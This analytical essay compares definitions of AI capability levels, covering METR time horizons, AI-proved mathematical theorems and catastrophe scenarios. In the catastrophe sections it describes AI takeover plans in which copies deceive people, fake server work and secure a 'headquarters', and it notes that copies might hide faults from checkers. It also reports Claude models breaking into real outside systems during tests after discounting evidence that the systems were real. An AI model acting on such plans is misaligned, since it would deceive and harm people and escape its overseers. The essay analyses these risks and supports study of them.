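*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, meaning that they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original data, from 2019 to 2025.

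Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, between the one-day and one-month marks on Ngo's scale. In the discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI* in 2023, Ngo put the systems of the time at one second and guessed, very haphazardly by his own account, that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. Twenty-seven hours is far longer than the roughly four minutes his guess would give today.

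The two measures differ, though, because Ngo asks whether a system beats most experts on most cognitive tasks, while METR asks whether it succeeds half the time on tasks mostly from software. METR's skilled humans also fail at some tasks, and models usually match or beat them on coding and optimisation, so the 50 per cent mark is not as far below Ngo's standard as it sounds. The larger difference is in breadth, since a 27-hour horizon in software gives little information about 27-hour jobs in diplomacy or interior design.

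The human times are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for such uncertainties. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too long or too short, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

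Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more damaging criticism using data on real work. He compared estimates based on METR's tasks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would reduce a seven-hour horizon to about 13 minutes. Much of the gap could come from differences between the people whose times were used, rather than from the models. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same faults, because the maintainers already knew the code. METR's human times resemble the contractors', while a company's staff are closer to maintainers. This difference also means that a model with a 27-hour horizon replaces far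 less than 27 hours of an experienced employee's time.

Such an employee has knowledge built up on the job. Steven Byrnes, the researcher who disputed Ngo's scale, describes spending a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he could list at once what a weaker laser would do to every aspect of performance, using concepts he had invented for that device. He expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, although that would also take a person a month, but he thought language models would never be able to do the lidar work. That prediction looks much riskier after the mathematics of 2026, but METR's software tasks do not test it.

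### Problems that a whole field had failed to solve

In autumn 2026 AI systems settled a series of problems that had been open to every mathematician in the world. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Problem | Open since | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Prime numbers are spread about as evenly as random ones would be |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Late 1960s | How fast the work of multiplying square tables of numbers must grow |
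| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Some simple-looking formulas have no short way to calculate them |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | For many problems, even slightly better approximations are out of reach, if P ≠ NP |

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous. One way to estimate how many primes there are up to *n* is to treat each whole number *x* as prime with probability 1/ln *x* and add up the probabilities. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, well below √*n*, which is a million in this case.

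On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled it within a day. They confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false theorem. Such checks matter because several AI results without a Lean certificate have failed, while nobody has had to retract one that had a certificate (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

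Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI, Alpöge. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and steered Claude to the corresponding place in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof also builds on an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem, and Alpöge's timeline of advances starts with a result about it that OpenAI released on 6 October. He and Claude had the proof by 16 November, 41 days later. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty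 years.

The Riemann proof is therefore an example of what one expert and an AI can do together, while the Unique Games Conjecture comes closer to an example of what AI can do alone. One consequence of the conjecture concerns the problem of splitting a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage.

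OpenAI's proof was one of 372 results the company released on 6 October, according to Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. Torres counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI listed no human authors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found that the proof rests on a "completely new bizarre code" unlike either of the codes her field would have used. The system could build on the field's papers, as any mathematician can, but it did more than recombine the methods in them.

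On 23 November, Anthropic then released a proof of a conjecture about the permanent of a square table of numbers, and OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The permanent is calculated by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, then adding up the products for every way of choosing the entries. Changing the sign of half the products before adding them gives the determinant, which computers can calculate quickly by a shortcut. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*. Anthropic proved that this number grows at least as fast as exp(*c*(ln *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*. For large enough *n*, this exceeds any fixed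 power *n*ᵏ, which equals exp(*k* ln *n*).

The following day OpenAI proved that the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices must grow at least as fast as *n* to the power 9/4, a rate achieved by a method it had already found. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by at least about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. The AI reached the answer before the experts and also showed that many of them had expected the wrong one.

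### What an open problem can and cannot measure

When a problem has stayed open for decades, everyone who tried to solve it has failed, including the ablest people in the field, who could all read what the others had published. Whoever solves it has outdone each of them on that problem. These results are therefore evidence of ability greater than one person's. An exam can't provide such evidence, because the people who set it already know the answers.

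They are weaker evidence of species-level capability. The mathematicians who failed were not working together, and many mathematicians avoided the most famous problems because years of effort might have produced nothing publishable. Nobody knows what a few thousand of them could have done by working together for a decade, let alone what all of humanity could do in a year. Alessandro Masullo had drafted 940 pages towards a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he said they were far from ready.

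A machine that solves open problems can also look more able than human experts when it is not, because open problems are the ones left over after people have solved what they could. Suppose that a field and a machine are equally able, that each can solve 100 of 1,000 problems, and that whether one can solve a problem is independent of whether the other can. The field goes first and solves its 100. The machine then solves about 90 of the remaining 900, none of which the experts could solve, and it looks far superior. If the machine had gone first, the field would have solved about 90 problems that the machine could not.

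Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers part of this by pointing out that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the sign to watch for. Until November one could suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The proof was also a surprise, since a week before the announcement users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected one around 2035. Naming the problem in advance rules out the suspicion that somebody chose the target afterwards, but it doesn't give a success rate, because people had also named P versus NP, which is still open.

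The number of results is harder to dismiss. No group of mathematicians has ever released hundreds of major theorems in a day, so the assumption that the field is as capable as AI on precisely stated problems now looks too generous to the field. AI seems to have reached group-level capability in that part of mathematics.

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent the definitions that later work depends on, and explain their results to one another. Moshkovitz described the Unique Games paper as so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at a line a second for 2,000 hours a year would take over two years, and the reader would probably understand very little of it. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the proof massively.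 Until they have tried, nobody can say whether it contains an idea that is too hard for people or is just extremely long.

### Work that a program cannot mark

Mathematics and programming suit AI partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and inexpensive way to check for success, such as Lean or a set of software tests. No comparable check exists for choosing a research direction, where it may take ten years to tell whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree.

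METR's latest tests include a few tasks of this sort. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but it has no time horizon in hours for them.

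Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Yudkowsky worries about what AI can do where success is easy to check. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

Both can be right. How much follows depends on how much of the world's important work people can test in this way, and on how far skill at such work carries over to the rest. The Unique Games proof is some evidence that it does carry over. The system invented a new kind of code, which people would associate with open-ended creativity, and its developers could check the result, so checkable work isn't necessarily routine. But checking told the developers only that the invention did its job. People had judged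 long before that the conjecture was worth proving.

### What would prove the next level

No AI system has yet been shown to outdo a large group of experts across most kinds of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project has defined a milestone that would test this in one field, AI research. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when an AI company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

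They base the forecast partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. From this they infer that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7-fold. That number describes people and machines working together, so it is little evidence of what the machines would do without the people. The milestone is a better test because it removes the people. But it still measures a company's preferences, and a company might choose machines somewhat worse than its staff if they cost a hundredth as much.

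Researchers could run a test closer to the DeepMind threshold by training a model only on text written before 2010, giving it a year, and comparing its results with what whole fields achieved in the decade after 2010. In mathematics, those achievements include Yitang Zhang's 2013 theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Using problems that people did solve would correct the bias that comes from testing machines only on problems people had failed to solve. Judges who did not know which work came from the model could compare open-ended results, such as new theories and questions. In fields that depend on experiments, the model would need access to laboratories equipped as they were in 2010.

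There may not be enough text from before 2010 to train a model as capable as today's, and keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. A single document mentioning that biologists use CRISPR to edit genes would reveal one of the main discoveries of the 2010s.

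## Which level is enough for catastrophe

A system could be dangerous long before it outdid a whole research field. The level of ability it would need depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. If a machine helped someone kill a million people, that would count, and so would a slow change that left everybody alive but permanently without influence over the future. These outcomes require different levels of ability, and the arguments that they could happen rest on different assumptions about what people and machines will do.

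### Misuse of a narrow ability

The lowest level involves no general intelligence. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had taken a program they used to steer drug designs away from toxicity and made it favor toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be deadly, more than any chemist could have proposed and scored in that time. One was the nerve agent VX, which was not in its training data.

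For this to lead to mass killing, somebody must want to do it, and the lack of a design must be what was stopping them. The second condition often fails. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own plant, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed over a dozen people, far fewer than the cult intended. Its attempts to spread anthrax hurt nobody. The cult already knew which substances to use but had trouble making and spreading them, and a list of molecules doesn't help with that. A system that could guide a beginner through laboratory work would remove more obstacles, and a disease that spreads by itself could do far more harm than a gas.

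### Human-level machines in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and assumes that training it takes far more computing than running it. Its developer could then use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently, so their number would grow.

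The starting number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, it uses about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so the computing for a training run of 10³⁰ operations would support about 300 million copies for a year. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would support only 300,000, and Karnofsky's argument would then rely much more on the later growth.

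Karnofsky argues that the copies could guard against people switching off their servers by first securing a "headquarters". They might get human allies to rent property for them through payment, deception or threats, or make a company's servers appear to still be doing the company's work. From there they could develop weapons or break into other computers. He expects some warning signs, but compares them to those before a revolution, when people hold off on attacking until they see a chance to win together.

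His whole argument openly assumes that AI systems around the world coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons for other essays. He also rejects the hope that rival companies' systems would hold one another in check, arguing that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. That is right only if the rival systems take the same side. Systems whose goals differ from ours may also differ from one another in their goals, and to act together they would need an agreement that each could trust.

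Secrecy would be difficult too. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of alerting somebody, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. But copies of one model tend to make the same decisions, so perhaps nearly all would keep quiet, or nearly all would refuse to take part.

### Conquests by small forces

Small groups have overpowered large societies before. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that a group with modest advantages in technology and experience can take over a much larger society, as Cortés and Pizarro did. The Spaniards were no smarter than the Aztecs or the Incas, so if the analogy to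 AI holds, it supports Karnofsky's claim that human-level machines would be enough.

The analogy is disputed because the Spaniards had a great deal of help. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population in 1520, and the Incas had just fought a civil war. Most of the besiegers of the Aztec capital were the Aztecs' local enemies, who may have outnumbered the Spaniards by a hundred to one. A defender of the analogy can answer that Karnofsky's machines would recruit allies too, but they could not count on an accidental epidemic.

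People also remember the conquests that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same advantages as Cortés. Eight years later, four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico. The successful conquests are existence proofs that a small force can defeat a large society without superior intelligence, but they don't show how often one would succeed.

### Influence lost without a fight

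Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a disaster in which no machine has to attack anybody. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies therefore earn money by making what workers want to buy. If machines could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, this would break down in steps:

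1. Companies that keep people closely in charge lose business to companies that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does consumers' influence over what it produces.
3. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the first three steps harder to reverse.

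Expectations can also speed up the process. If people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need the machines sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of it falls from 60 per cent to 6, total wages stay the same. Workers are no poorer, but they are disempowered relative to the rest of the economy. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if machines compete with them for land, energy and raw materials. If the prices of these also rose tenfold, the same wages would buy a tenth as much of them, and people might struggle to afford food.

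This argument doesn't depend on a plot or a sudden jump in ability. Its main premise is that people's influence rests on being needed, and the evidence for that is mixed. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, but they vote, own property and have a lot of political influence, although their states still need other people's work. Governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are autocracies. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, so good institutions can survive for decades when a government has other sources of money. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs, so even Norway is a weak test of what happens when people are no longer needed.

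*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. The account by Kulveit and colleagues does depend on this assumption. Disempowerment could begin with quite modest systems, but it could be completed only if machines eventually competed with people in almost every role, including manual ones. That requires human-level ability at a low price, but not superintelligence under any definition that compares AI with groups of people.

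### A mind far above people

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a much higher level. They conclude in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everybody will die. They reason that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system gets from training, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals other than human welfare. It would see that people might switch it off or build a rival, and that they use energy and materials it could use. It would then defeat humanity by some method that nobody can name in advance, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess engine without predicting its moves.

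The chess comparison is fair in that we can often predict who will win without knowing how, but both sides in chess start with equal forces. An engine left with only its king can't win, however well it plays. A superintelligence running on a single isolated computer would also start from a weak position, unlike one that ran most of the world's factories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to escape from a weak position by persuading people or finding faults in software. This is plausible for a mind with the advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees, but less clearly so for a machine that is only somewhat better than the best human at most things.

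Their conclusion is the most severe and needs the strongest premises. It requires people to build a kind of mind that has no known example, and to do so before they learn how to control what it wants.

### Doubts about rapid growth

Good and later writers have expected a mind of this kind to arrive through an intelligence explosion, with each machine designing a better one. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the evidence for the growth this requires is far too weak. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that fast growth often stops. A well-known projection from 1960 gave an infinite human population by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

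Thorstad expects AI to slow down too, partly because ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Thorstad attributes this to the problems rather than the people working on them, so replacing the people with machines would not remove the difficulty.

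The philosopher David Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion by pointing to Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet unable to design a computer.

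A theorem in Ord's paper on intelligence explosions helps to show how much these doubts prove. If a system improves in generations, its ability becomes infinite in a finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the generations add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to infinity.

In Ord's example, generation *n* takes time proportional to 1/*n*^1.01 and adds 1/*n* to the system's ability. Each improvement is smaller than the last, but the system still explodes, so an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. An explosion in this sense can still be slow. If the first generation takes a year and adds one unit of ability, the first ten units take about nine and a half years, and ability becomes infinite only after a century. If no generation can be shorter than some minimum, such as the week it takes to train a model, the first condition fails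 and ability never becomes infinite, though it could still grow extremely fast.

Thorstad's argument about measurement is weaker. He observes that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in the ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's. He also invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR has since supplied one, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Neither measure shows that intelligence itself grows exponentially, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

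A society could also get a thousand times as much intellectual work by running more machines, even if none of them were a thousand times as intelligent. Thorstad's doubts therefore apply most strongly to a sudden leap to a mind far above ours.

### Power and people with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to replace the "slippery" idea of intelligence with capability and power, which can differ, as with a brilliant prisoner who has little power.

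They argue that people became powerful by mastering tools, and that AI is another tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system that designs an excellent drug still can't sell it without a regulator's approval. Institutions also change slowly. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

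People with AI tools are the right comparison for many questions, such as whether a bank can defend itself against criminals who use AI. But this comparison only works if the tools act on behalf of the people using them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the defenders' own AI systems have joined the attack, so the defenders would have to manage without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers can keep AI under control even if it doesn't share human goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The reply *AI is not normal technology* calls it deeply wrong to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

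External limits sometimes fail because of ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no sign that they tried to hide their actions. These models were well below superintelligence by any definition based on groups, so the incidents are evidence about present harms, not about Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario. They also give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because a correct setup would have prevented the intrusions.

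Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction has held, but only just. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, the professionals were far ahead. The second prediction now looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity may not be what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by acting against one's interests, but it does cost the giver money.

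The emphasis on power doesn't address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that people will hand power over because it is to their advantage. The two sides disagree about what competition will do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to those without it, because machines will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Economists could look for evidence by comparing firms in the same industry that do and don't require a person to approve a machine's decisions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but now call for serious institutional reform and a more resilient society.

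### Two ways of mixing up the levels

People who argue about these dangers often use evidence for one level of intelligence to support a claim about another. Someone might say that brains prove superintelligence is possible, and that a superintelligence would outwit humanity as easily as people outwit chimpanzees. "Superintelligence" has a different meaning in each claim, because brains are an existence proof of human-level intelligence, but the comparison with chimpanzees concerns a mind far above that.

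A similar slip appears in the publicity for the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, released in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It also quotes the actor Stephen Fry as saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". The definition doesn't imply this, just as a company's owner can still dismiss staff who outperform them at most tasks.

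Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss every danger because godlike ability is impossible. Pizarro captured an emperor without being able to forecast next year's weather day by day or try every possible plan, which physics prevents any machine from doing too. Thorstad's paper, if correct, gives good reason to doubt that a machine will soon be thousands of times as intelligent as people, but not to doubt that a few hundred million human-level machines would be dangerous, or that people could gradually lose their influence.

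### What the choice of level changes

Which danger people have in mind affects what they should do about it:

| Danger | Can people check the machine's work? | Likely warning | What a ban would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a narrow ability | Yes, but the user has no wish to | Smaller attacks and failed ones | Particular tools, or access to them |
| Human-level machines in large numbers | One machine's work, but not all of it | Scattered incidents, then perhaps a sudden attack | How many copies run, and what they control |
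| Gradual loss of influence | Yes, at a growing cost | Years of economic data, with no decisive event | Which decisions machines may take |
| A mind far above people | Only where a test can replace understanding | Possibly none | Building the system at all |

Even at the human level, machines would produce too much work for people to check. If one person can supervise ten machines that each work at human speed, 300 million machines need 30 million supervisors. Other machines could do most of the checking, but copies of one model tend to miss the same faults, and in Karnofsky's scenario they might hide faults on purpose.

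Even a single piece of work by a mind far more capable than people could be too hard for them to check. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 shows that this needn't always matter, because a simple program can confirm each step of a proof that nobody has read in full. No such program exists for an economic policy or the design of a new organism. People would have to try the plan to see what it did, and if it was meant to harm them, they might find out only after it had.

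The amount of warning also depends on how the machines behave. A weak system with bad aims may reveal them by trying something and failing, while one capable enough to predict the failure has a reason to wait. Gradual disempowerment involves no hiding, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as a process with many agents and no single defining event. People might therefore see every step and never agree that it was time to stop. A government could track labour's share of income, or the share of loans and prison sentences that machines decide, and commit in advance to a limit.

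### One system under several definitions

What a ban would cover depends on its wording. Suppose that a company builds a system with these properties:

- It outperforms the best individual at 80 per cent of cognitive tasks and matches an ordinary professional at the rest.
- It works for weeks without supervision and can modify and retrain itself.
- A million copies of it working together still do worse than the largest groups of human experts on most problems.

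The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The company's system doesn't meet that description, because 80 per cent of tasks is not essentially all of them. The Statement's announcement uses the word "most" instead, and the system qualifies under that wording if it has to beat people one at a time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the target as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which is too vague to settle whether the system qualifies.

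The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sets a higher standard in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise". The company's system falls well short of this, and also short of what he calls full AGI, which must perform essentially all tasks at or above the level of top experts. The system comes closest to his "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level.

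A draft US law sets a much lower threshold. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up federal testing of advanced AI. The bill counts a system as an artificial superintelligence only if it works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and is potentially able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control. The company's system meets the first two conditions and, since it can retrain itself, probably the third.

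| Definition | Whom the system must beat | On how many tasks | Is the company's system a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all | No |
| The Statement's announcement | All humans | Most | Yes, if it faces them one at a time |
| Aguirre | Collective human expertise | All domains | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Humans, whom it need only match | Most | Probably |

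If Karnofsky or Kulveit and colleagues are right, this system could be enough for a catastrophe. A ban that used the Statement's wording would still allow it, while the bill's wording would prohibit it along with systems no more capable than an ordinary professional. A ban that used the meaning US agencies have had to give "super intelligence" since September 2026 would be far too broad, because it would cover spam filters.

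Aguirre's essay deals with part of this problem by treating full AGI as a danger in its own right, so its argument depends less on where superintelligence begins. The Statement could do the same by naming a lower level, but it might then lose signatories who object only to machines far beyond human ability.

A ban on development also has to apply before anybody can test the finished system, so lawmakers look for something they can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing used in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but developers get more ability from each operation every year, so the systems just below it keep getting more capable.
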